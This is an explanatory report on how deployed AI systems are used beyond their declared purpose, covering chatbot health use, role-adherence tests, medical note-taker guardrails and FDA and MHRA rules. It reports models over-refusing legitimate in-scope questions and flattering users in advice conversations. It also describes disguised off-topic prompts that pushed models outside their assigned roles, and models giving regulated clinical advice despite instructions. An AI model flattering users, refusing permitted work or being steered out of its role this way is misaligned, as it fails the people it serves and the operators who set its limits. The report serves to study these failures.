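A company that builds a product on a model may give it dozens of standing rules. Kutomanov measured how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow at once. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. After 642,430 checks, he estimated that the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, that number fell to about 18 or 19.

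GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and real instructions are more varied than word swaps. The experiment is valuable for the form of its result, a limit with a stated success threshold and margin of error. A developer could put such a limit on a model card beside the context window. Kutomanov's review suggests this would be useful for larger models too. In a test that asked for a business report containing 500 specified words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

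The developer would have to choose carefully how to check the answers. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. Another language model graded 66% of the answers as following all ten. A program that checked the same requirements passed only 21%, so a card based on the first figure would have overstated the success rate by about three times.

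### Which gaps recur and which have shrunk

The overclaims about language models share a源 source in that developers measure or advertise one step of a task, while users depend on the whole task. A context window is the amount of text a model accepts, a search rate is how often it looks something up, and an exam score indicates medical knowledge. The model can still fail at a later step, when it adds up the items in the text, turns the search results into a complete answer, or explains a diagnosis to a worried patient. Testing the final result would reveal these failures, but it is more expensive, particularly when it requires hundreds of human participants.

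Models perform worse than average for children under two in medicine and for people who ask about voting in Spanish, and average scores don't show these gaps. The Spanish gap may narrow as models improve, since GPT-5.5 had both the best English results and the smallest drop in Spanish. Factual errors about voting have become much rarer since 2024.

The gap between a chatbot's medical knowledge and what its users learn from it may last longer. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little. To narrow the gap, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main recommendation harder to overlook, and only another trial with people could show whether it did.

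Unclaimed competence differs from the other gaps because a better model would widen it. If Lunit improved its program until it read every ten-year-old's X-ray correctly, the certificate would still cover only patients aged 14 and over. The gap closes only if somebody tests the program on children and the maker applies to extend the label. That costs money, and the market for children's products is generally smaller, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

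## Do users and deployed systems keep to the declared purpose?

Lunit's X-ray program produced readings for children as young as two, although it is certified only for patients aged 14 and over. A declared purpose restricts use only if people follow it or the system enforces it. Many people take personal problems to general chatbots, including problems that the developers' terms or executives have warned against using them for. A company can give a chatbot one narrow job and tell it to decline all other requests, but in tests, models have often answered them anyway.

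### What people ask general chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI estimated that 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that more than 5% of all messages were about health care, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Many of them may have had nobody else to ask at the time. An OpenAI manager quoted by Willison (2026) said that seven in ten US health messages were sent outside clinic hours, and about 600,000 a week came from people in "hospital deserts", a 30-minute drive from the nearest hospital.

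OpenAI offers a health version of ChatGPT, so asking ChatGPT about a rash hardly departs from its declared purpose. Asking Copilot is a clearer departure, because Microsoft's 2025 terms said that Copilot was only for entertainment. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions. The conversations don't show how many of these people relied on the answers, but probably few of them were asking for entertainment.

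People also ask chatbots for help with personal decisions. Anthropic sampled conversations from about 639,000 Claude users in March and April 2026 and found that roughly 38,000 (6%) asked what they should do in their personal lives. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The remaining 24% fell into five other categories, one of which was legal questions. Anthropic left out requests for general information, so the total number of legal questions was probably higher.

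According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, a Stanford lab studied about 250,000 Claude conversations to look for high-stakes work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The lab found that users were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a vendor's blog post, puts the high-stakes share at nearly a quarter for legal and financial guidance, compared with 12% for all conversations that contained a task.

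Estimates of emotional use vary widely. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classed only 1.9% of conversations as about relationships and personal reflections, which its researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Emotional use appears much more common in surveys. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 10% of US adults and 20% of those under 30 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

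These figures are compatible because OpenAI counted conversations and the surveys counted people. One person may have a hundred conversations about spreadsheets and one about a divorce. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full histories. Only 7.7% of the conversations were about health, but 60% of the users had at least one. A developer that looked only at the share of conversations might decide a use was too rare to need testing, even though most of its users had tried it.

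Some companies sell AI products as companions, so not all companionship is off-label. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned people not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, but ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* gives the reason as a lack of legal confidentiality, so his warning is not evidence of how well ChatGPT responds. Anthropic tested one aspect of quality by using an automatic classifier to detect flattery and a failure to push back. It found such behaviour in 9% of the personal guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, according to an extract posted by Willison (2026).

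The Gallup survey also found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gault notes that the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to use AI this way, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

### How risky are real health conversations?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers in 15,555 health conversations. The ratings reflected how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. In each country, between 21% and 26% of conversations counted as high-risk, meaning their worst answer scored 3 or lower on a scale of 1 to 7.

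The risk depended heavily on what people asked. Requests for general health information were high-risk in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or the care of a particular condition. The latter are closest to the tailored medical advice that OpenAI's policy restricts, so the company's caution here matches the measured risk.

Some advice was dangerous only because of who received it, such as fasting, which may be safe for a healthy adult but not for someone with an ulcer. The researchers therefore had Gemini rate 5,657 of the conversations again, using a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Fitness advice, which had been among the safest categories, became one of the riskiest.

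Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said answers become more reliable when they draw on the patient's circumstances. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT often adapted its tone and content to the user without adding the necessary warnings. But ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier conversation in the profile, so missing information may explain some of the extra risk.

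The ratings measure risk, not actual injury. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. In 61, the model gave incorrect or harmful advice, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. Nobody checked for dangerous answers that Gemini had missed, and no clinician reviewed the ratings. The users were paid crowdworkers, who may not be representative of their countries' populations.

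Judging a conversation by its worst answer also makes long conversations look riskier. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of a low score, a ten-answer conversation would have an 18% chance of counting as high-risk. The study found that the high-risk rate rose with each major ChatGPT version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in two of them with GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less often and hold longer conversations. The rate could therefore rise even if individual answers were no less safe.

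### An intensive-care score used for other decisions

Professionals also find uses that developers did not plan. *Beyond prediction*, by Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues, describes how clinicians at the University of Virginia used CoMET, a program that estimates how much a patient's risk of sudden deterioration has risen. CoMET combines heart and breathing signals, laboratory results and nurses' measurements, and updates its score every 15 minutes. Its developers trained it on events such as sepsis, bleeding and emergency intubation, so that staff could act before a patient collapsed. The paper gives three examples of "off-target" use.

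In the first case, clinicians used the score to judge a treatment. A 44-year-old transplant patient had recovered enough from septic shock to leave intensive care, but then his score rose to a level indicating nearly four times the normal risk. His doctors tested the infection and found it resistant to his antibiotic. After they changed the drug, the score fell.

The second patient, a 73-year-old man, had suffered a perforated heart during a procedure. His risk score stayed near six while doctors treated him for excess fluid. After an X-ray showed pneumonia, they gave him antibiotics. His score fell below two, and he went home two days later. The paper presents the low score as a sign that he was ready for discharge.

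In the third example, staff used a display of all the patients' scores to compare how ill the patients were. A doctor could use it to decide where to start the morning round, and a senior nurse could use it to assign staff.

The first use is close to the declared one, since a warning of sepsis is supposed to make doctors look for a cause. The other two require more evidence. A low risk of deterioration in a monitored hospital bed does not show that a patient will be safe at home, and a stable patient who cannot eat or wash unaided may need more nursing than an unstable one. The paper has no data on outcomes, such as how many patients with low scores returned to hospital after discharge, and it calls for long-term data on such uses and their results. Two of its five authors work for the maker of CoMET.

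A check on CoMET's inputs could not have detected any of these uses, because the data and the patients were the usual ones. Only the decision that clinicians based on the score was different. The maker could find out about such uses by asking clinicians, as Keim-Malpass and colleagues did.

### Do models stay within an assigned role?

A chatbot receives requests in words, so it can often detect when one is off-topic. Companies usually set its role through standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. Each model was given 21 narrow roles, including helping bank customers and scheduling medical appointments. The instructions stated the role, what the model should and should not do, and how to decline, with examples.

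Each role had 50 in-scope questions, which three people had checked. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual ones from a standard test of general knowledge. The researchers also made a version of each that disguised it as part of the assigned role. They measured scope adherence by combining the share of in-scope questions that a model accepted, A, with the share of off-topic questions that it refused, R:

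score = 2AR / (A + R)

R is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-scope questions but refused only 69.73% of the plain off-topic ones and 4.21% of the disguised ones. R is therefore 36.97%, and the score is

2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

An ordinary average of A and R would be 68. The researchers use the harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low. A model that answered everything or refused everything would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

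The table shows English results for some of the models, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
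| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

Models with similar scores can have opposite faults. Mistral turned away more than a quarter of legitimate questions, while Qwen accepted nearly all of them but also answered most of the questions that were disguised to look legitimate. A bank might prefer Qwen if it wanted to serve every customer, or Mistral if it feared misuse. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect, lowering the score of Qwen-3 32B from 72 to 34 but raising that of Qwen-3 30B from 65 to 89.

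The score weights disguised and plain questions equally, although ordinary customers probably ask few disguised ones. If only 1% of off-topic questions were disguised, Llama's score would be about 82. But answering one disguised question can make a model less likely to refuse later off-topic questions. In a human resources role, Llama normally refused nearly all plain off-topic questions, but after it had answered a disguised one, it refused only 53% of the plain ones that followed.

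Lei and colleagues argue that a model that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has lost control and may break more important rules too. They may be right, but the test did not measure harm. Most large models can answer general-knowledge questions well, so many of the off-topic answers were probably correct, and a bank's chatbot does the bank little harm by naming a capital city. A wrong answer about a customer's mortgage would be worse, yet it would count as a success in the test because the question was in scope.

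### Reminding a model of its role

The researchers also tried adding a short instruction after each user's message. One told the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, which can make a disguised request easier to recognize. The other told it to forget the text above, focus on its standing instructions and then respond. The table gives the scores in English.

| Model | No addition | Restate the request | Return to the instructions |
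|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 57.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

The second instruction improved Llama's score by 41 points, because Llama refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4% and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. But it made Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted only 19% of in-scope questions with the instruction, compared with 67% without it. A company needs to test such an instruction on its own model and in each language it serves, using both in-scope and off-topic questions.

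These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to products built on current models. The best closed models already did well without a reminder. The researchers caution that a high score does not guarantee that a model will keep to its role. They also found another disguise that got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question outside their roles.

### A medical note-taker in real use

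TORTUS, a UK company, makes a program that transcribes medical consultations and drafts notes and letters from them. The company says the program is not intended to replace a clinician's decisions, including diagnosis and treatment, and users must review each draft. TORTUS tested whether the drafts stayed within this purpose and published the results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, and the Airlock is its programme for exploring regulatory problems with AI products.

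The product has two guardrails. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and anything the clinician has typed, then removes or rewrites statements that neither supports. The Context Guardrail screens what the clinician types, to block requests such as one for a likely diagnosis and treatment plan.

To measure what it calls scope drift, TORTUS split each note into chunks and picked out those that the source material did not support. It then used GPT-5.2 to assess whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision, and counted those that could as drift. The company ran this test on simulated consultations, to which it had added requests meant to change the program's behaviour, and on 580 real ones. The tests on real consultations ran in the background and did not affect the notes clinicians received.

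| Guardrails on | Simulated: chunks with drift | Simulated: notes with drift | Real: chunks with drift | Real: notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 56% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 1.7% | 42% | 2.8% | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 13% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10% | 1.2% | 20% |

TORTUS's summary gives the last real-world chunk figure as 1.3% instead of 1.2%. Either way, the Shell accounts for nearly all the improvement. Even with both guardrails on, one real note in five contained an unsupported statement that could affect a decision, and the clinician had to catch it.

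The Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect in real use. TORTUS thinks this is because clinicians rarely try to use the program for anything other than its declared purpose. That is plausible, but the guardrail also had nothing to screen in about 85% of consultations, because clinicians typed no extra information. In the 87 consultations where they did, it still had no significant effect, though that sample is too small to rule out a benefit. The company does not routinely store what clinicians type, so it could not simply count requests for a diagnosis.

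Hallucination is a poor measure of scope drift. In one of TORTUS's examples, a note recorded that the doctor had told the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, when the doctor had not. This is a serious mistake, but it is an overclaim rather than scope drift, because the program was still doing its declared job of writing a note, though badly. The MHRA likewise groups hallucination with performance and safety risks, separately from outputs that a company deliberately designs to support clinical decisions.

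The measure can also miss real changes of purpose. Suppose a doctor asks for a likely diagnosis and the program correctly infers one from the symptoms in the transcript. If the checker accepts the diagnosis as supported, GPT-5.2 never assesses it, and the note counts as free of drift. A program that regularly gave well-founded treatment advice could likewise receive a drift score of zero.

The definition of drift also partly explains the Shell's success, because the Shell removes unsupported statements and only those can count as drift. The test is good evidence that the Shell reduces invented content, which is valuable in a medical record. To test scope, clinicians would also have to read the supported statements and mark any that recommend a diagnosis or treatment the doctor had not mentioned.

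### Rejecting requests before the model answers

Another approach is to put a separate check, or gate, in front of the model. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built one that uses the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder converts these numbers into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, such as company takeovers or software updates.

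The gate keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, after discarding very common ones. From in-scope examples alone, it learns how often feature i in one layer leads to feature j in the next. It then gives a new request an anomaly score:

anomaly score = average of −log p(j | i)

The average covers all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. Familiar transitions have a high probability and add little to the score, while rare ones add a lot. The gate rejects a request if its score exceeds a threshold. An operator therefore doesn't need to collect examples of everything users might ask outside the domain.

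A lower threshold catches more out-of-scope requests but also rejects more legitimate ones. Shaheen and Mendelson tested two small Gemma 2 models, setting the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts and measuring how many in-scope texts were wrongly rejected. In the easier tests, the in-scope texts were newsgroup posts, and the out-of-scope texts came from quite different collections, such as film reviews. The gate wrongly rejected between 3% and 62% of the newsgroup posts. An existing method, which compares the original model with a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text, rejected less than 2%.

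The harder tests used texts of the same kind on different subjects. When one category of news was in scope and three were not, the new gate wrongly rejected between 3% and 59% of in-scope articles, depending on the category and model, compared with 67% to 80% for the older method. On a collection of requests with 150 permitted purposes, from banking to mechanical instructions, the new gate rejected 83% of legitimate requests with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one.

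When most users keep to the declared purpose, even a moderate false-rejection rate can mean that most rejections are mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are in scope and the gate wrongly rejects 16% of them, as it did with the larger model in one of the easier tests. It would turn away 152 legitimate requests and about 48 of the 50 out-of-scope ones, so about three in four rejections would be mistakes. The older method wrongly rejected 0.3% in the same test, which would be about three of the 950 legitimate requests.

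Some of the errors come from the domain's unclear boundary rather than from the gate. When only business news was in scope, the technology articles that got through the gate were mostly about technology companies' profits and sales. A carmaker can check a car's position against a map of approved roads, but business and technology news have no such clear boundary. A company that wants a reliable gate first has to decide whether requests that fit both categories are in scope.

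The company also has to decide what happens to a rejected request. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that systems refuse or redirect out-of-scope questions, and that developers explicitly test this. Redirecting rejected requests to a staff member would make the gate's mistakes less harmful to users. In the example above, that person would receive about 200 requests, answer the 152 legitimate ones and decline the other 48.

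## How do medical regulators treat off-label use of AI?

US law controls off-label use mainly by restricting what makers may promote, and leaves most decisions about individual patients to clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first defined intended use in a regulation in 1952. It now has to apply that definition to software that reads brain scans and to chatbots that millions of people ask about their health.

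### The maker's intent and the clinician's choice

The legal status of a chest X-ray program that the FDA has cleared for adults depends on what its maker intends it for. The current regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Objective intent is what the evidence indicates, regardless of what the maker claims to have intended. That evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

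A product's intended use determines whether it is a medical device. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The maker of a device must have evidence to support its intended use. The maker of the X-ray program had to support its use on adults, and would need a new clearance and evidence about children to sell it for children as well.

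If the maker skips this step and advertises the program to children's hospitals, the advertisements are evidence of an intended use that the FDA has not cleared. According to The National Law Review, this can make the product legally "misbranded" and expose the maker to civil or criminal penalties. A distributor who intends a product for a different use must also supply labelling for that use. By the same logic, a company that sells a general language model as a symptom checker gives it a medical purpose, even if the model's developer intended none.

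A doctor at the children's hospital may still use the adult program on a child. Clinicians remain free to use medical products outside the label, according to BioWorld. Lawyers often call this the practice-of-medicine exception. The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors, who may face malpractice claims if their choices cause harm.

Under the regulation, the FDA also will not conclude that a firm intends an unapproved use of an authorised device solely because the firm knows that health care providers use it that way. Without this protection, a firm would have good reason not to ask hospitals how they use its software.

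A maker can warn about off-label use with less legal risk than it can encourage it. The FDA explained in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, that it would not treat a firm's specific safety warnings to clinicians about an unapproved use as evidence that the firm intends that use. The maker of the X-ray program could therefore tell hospitals that the program raises many false alarms on infants. If it advertised that the program reads ten-year-olds' X-rays well, it would be promoting an uncleared use, even if the claim were true. The rule stops makers from promoting uses that nobody has reviewed, but it also makes hospitals more likely to hear from a maker about where its product fails off-label than about where it works well.

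### Stroke software that clinicians relied on for diagnosis

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, concerned products meant only for triage. They flag suspicious scans so that a specialist reads those first, but a specialist still has to read all the others.

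Information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know this, so the FDA reminded them that a patient whose scan has no flag may still have a blockage. It added that some products are not designed or tested to check every artery in the brain, and told providers to find out from the labelling or the manufacturer which arteries their product covers.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans contain a blockage and the software flags 90 of them. If a hospital uses the software as intended, to prioritize scans, a specialist still reads the ten it missed, but later than would be ideal. If the hospital instead treats unflagged scans as clear, nobody checks those ten and the blockages go undiagnosed, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

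In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance on the software might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient with little time. If so, a reminder will help only a little, because the staff most tempted to treat the software's output as a diagnosis have the least time to wait for an actual one.

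The letter also shows the limits of the FDA's role. The agency recommended that clinicians follow the intended use and said it was working with manufacturers to make sure clinicians knew about it, but it did not order hospitals to stop. The manufacturers' knowledge of the practice would not by itself have shown that they intended it. If their sales staff had taught hospitals to skip unflagged scans, the FDA could have treated that as evidence of intent, as it does other statements made in training sessions.

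### Decision support and wellness products

Congress has removed some kinds of health software from the definition of a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two of them, decision support for clinicians and products for general wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency made the revisions without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

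FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that decision support must meet to fall outside medical device law. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so they do not rely primarily on the software.

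Software that offers only one recommendation normally fails the third condition. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The guidance includes pairs of examples to show the limits of this policy.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA will still oversee as a device |
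|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury |

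Urgency matters because people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. Over-reliance was also the danger with the stroke software, which would be a device regardless of urgency because it analyses images.

None of the four conditions sets a minimum accuracy, so a program that recommends poor treatments could meet them all, and one that reads medical images could not, however accurate it was. The FDA does recommend that makers tell clinicians the intended users and patients, describe the data behind the software, and report validation results, including any groups of patients on whom performance is untested. This is much of the information that the US disclosure rule for hospital software will stop requiring on 28 December. A maker that wants to stay outside device law still has a reason to supply it, although the guidance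 is not binding and allows other approaches.

The exemption covers only software for professionals. According to the FDA, software functions that support or give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device, though under other policies it may choose not to enforce the rules against some of them. Even if a chatbot gives a doctor and a patient the same answer to the same question, only the version for doctors could qualify for the exemption.

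A maker can instead present a consumer product as promoting wellness. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products whose only purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by tracking sleep or helping people manage stress. A product loses this treatment if its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes, among other things, diagnostic thresholds or guidance on treatment. FDA therefore considers more than the maker's description of the product. The National Law Review cites a letter about a consumer product with "medical grade" insights as an example of how claims and presentation can cause a wellness product to be treated as a medical device.

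The guidance is less clear about naming diseases. It lists references to specific diseases as disqualifying a product, but elsewhere allows a claim that breathing exercises may help people live well with migraines. A chatbot that suggests regular bedtimes to someone with migraines could probably stay within the policy, but one that tells a user their headache is probably a migraine and names a drug for it could not.

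### Can a disclaimer keep a chatbot outside device law?

A chatbot that falls outside the wellness policy is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and makers of general chatbots deny that intent. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions.

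Courts have often looked past what sellers say a product is for. An appeals court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". The FDA's 2021 explanation of its rule on intended uses describes a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic marijuana as incense, labelled "not for human consumption". The defendants knew that customers bought it to use as a drug, and a jury convicted them of distributing misbranded drugs. In another case, several people were accused of selling unlabelled balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, and the court said the lack of a label might even strengthen the evidence of their intent.

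These cases could support an argument that a chatbot's outputs should count for more than its disclaimers. Under the regulation, a maker's knowledge that its product is used for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of intent, and OpenAI has estimated that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. The protection for makers who merely know of off-label use may not apply to a general chatbot. It covers authorised or exempt devices used by health care providers, whereas a general chatbot may have no authorisation and most of its users are not clinicians.

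A model's outputs can also resemble a device's even when someone has tried to prevent it. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules on decision support. Both readily gave the kind of support that would require authorisation. Those models are old, and the stronger models in Lei and colleagues' tests followed their assigned roles much better, so the experiment does not show how often a current chatbot would do the same.

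The counterargument is that a chatbot has many other uses. The laughing gas sellers' customers had one obvious purpose. In a case about surgical gloves, the maker denied that they were for medical use, but its only customer bought them solely for that purpose. By contrast, OpenAI reported that just over 5% of ChatGPT's messages were about health care. If known medical use were enough to make a product a medical device, search engines and mobile phones might be medical devices too. The maker of a general chatbot could not realistically validate it for every disease a user might mention, so the maker might have it refuse all health questions. That would leave many people without help at night or far from a hospital.

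The FDA's regulation counts a product's design as evidence of intent. The classic example is a stent whose size fits a different use from the one on its label. Some public commenters objected that this rule would discourage products with several uses, and the FDA replied that its long-standing policy had not held back innovation. The objection is much stronger for language models, because developers design them to handle almost any request.

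The maker of ordinary software can lock a function that it has not submitted for review, and must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A chatbot's developer has no equally reliable lock, because the same model that drafts an email can also suggest a diagnosis, and may do so even when instructed not to.

A product's outputs are probably most useful as evidence of its maker's intent, not as a replacement for it. A regulator could describe symptoms to the product many times, record how often it names a disease or recommends a treatment, then check whether the maker had trained, tested or advertised it for this. An occasional diagnosis from a writing assistant would be weak evidence of intent. But if a company invites people to describe their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care, a disclaimer in the terms of use should not outweigh what the product does.

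### Unintended drift and extended purpose in the UK

UK law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. The MHRA's AI Airlock report of July 2026, which is not formal policy, distinguishes two ways a medical language model's output can go beyond that purpose. One is unintended behaviour, such as inventing a statement, omitting something important or making an unjustified inference. The maker should treat this as a safety risk, reduce it with controls and monitor it after sale. The other is output that the maker deliberately designs to organise, prioritise or support clinical decisions. This may extend the intended purpose and put the product in a higher device class, for example if the output is meant to be clinicians' primary basis for decisions or to replace their decisions.

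A product's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. TORTUS itself certified its note-taking program as Class I, the lowest class. No approved body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) oversees the safety monitoring of Class I products after sale. A maker therefore benefits if the regulator treats a borderline output as an accident.

Unlike the MHRA report, TORTUS itself argues that unintended changes can also move a product into a higher class, for instance when a change in the model or in how clinicians use it goes unrecognised. If an update made a note-taker start adding likely diagnoses, the maker would have a fault to fix under the MHRA report's distinction, but on TORTUS's view the product may already be in the wrong class.

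The disagreement matters most when the fault persists. If the maker discovers that its product gives diagnoses and leaves them in because clinicians like them, it has in effect chosen to offer them. A time limit would make the distinction easier to apply. Once a maker knows that its product does this regularly, it could have, say, three months to stop the diagnoses or apply for the higher class.

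Any rule on off-label use depends on someone noticing it. TORTUS says there is no established way to detect a departure from the intended purpose, and that detection relies largely on clinicians reviewing each draft.

### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Clinicians' freedom to use products off-label is easiest to defend for drugs. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law journal note, accepts that off-label prescribing is common and often helps patients. But it doubts that clinicians should have the same freedom with AI, because they are not specialists in how AI behaves off-label and often cannot find out how a program reached its result.

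A drug's active ingredient also stays the same while evidence about it builds up, so doctors who prescribe the drug off-label in 2026 can use studies from 2010. Commercial language models, however, may change continuously. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors sometimes do not disclose a precise version identifier, and advises researchers to report when a vendor does not guarantee a stable version during a study. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the model now on sale.

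Suppose a hospital checks an adult X-ray program on 20 children's X-rays a week. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300 cases without a mistake to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, which would take 15 weeks. If the maker updates the program every ten weeks, the hospital can check only 200 cases on each version, so the lowest bound it can reach is 1.5%.

However, the hospital can keep the X-rays and run them all through each new version, perhaps in a day, without putting any child at risk. Agarwal and colleagues studied Lunit's program on children in much this way. Such studies could inform off-label use of imaging software faster than trials could for a drug, because nobody can retest a drug on last year's patients. But they would not show how doctors act on the results, which was the subject of the stroke letter.

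Frequent updates are also less of a problem for some medical software than for general chatbots. The FDA can authorise in advance a maker's plan for updating an AI device within set limits. A hospital that knows which version it has and what may change can judge whether an older study still applies.

Unlike a drug, AI can be used off-label without anyone deciding to do so. A doctor has to choose to prescribe an adult drug for a child, and a pharmacist may question it. If a hospital automatically sends every chest X-ray to the same program, the program may process a child's image before anyone has considered the child's age. The practice-of-medicine exception is meant to protect a clinician's judgement, but no clinician has made a judgement in this case.

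### Should clinicians use imaging AI off-label?

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says it is unacceptable, and may endanger the patient, to give an AI program a task it was not designed for, or to let it read scans first when its maker designed it as a second reader.

Whitney and colleagues argue that a complete ban on off-label use could deny patients benefits, though they accept that using AI for other tasks or populations can be medically and ethically problematic. They compare three models of ethical responsibility and favour one in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for making future use safe, which they think encourages practical precautions before anyone is harmed.

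The evidence on children supports allowing off-label use under conditions more than it supports a ban. Lunit's program did well on many school-age children and much worse on the youngest. After testing such a program on its own stored images and telling the family, a hospital without a paediatric radiologist at night might reasonably use it as a second opinion on a ten-year-old, but not on a baby.

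The guide's warning about first and second readers is harder to answer. A program may be less accurate on a new group of patients, but a radiologist who still reads every image can catch some of its mistakes. Replacing the radiologist with the program removes that check, even for patients the label covers. Good accuracy in a study where doctors read every scan does not justify using the program without them.

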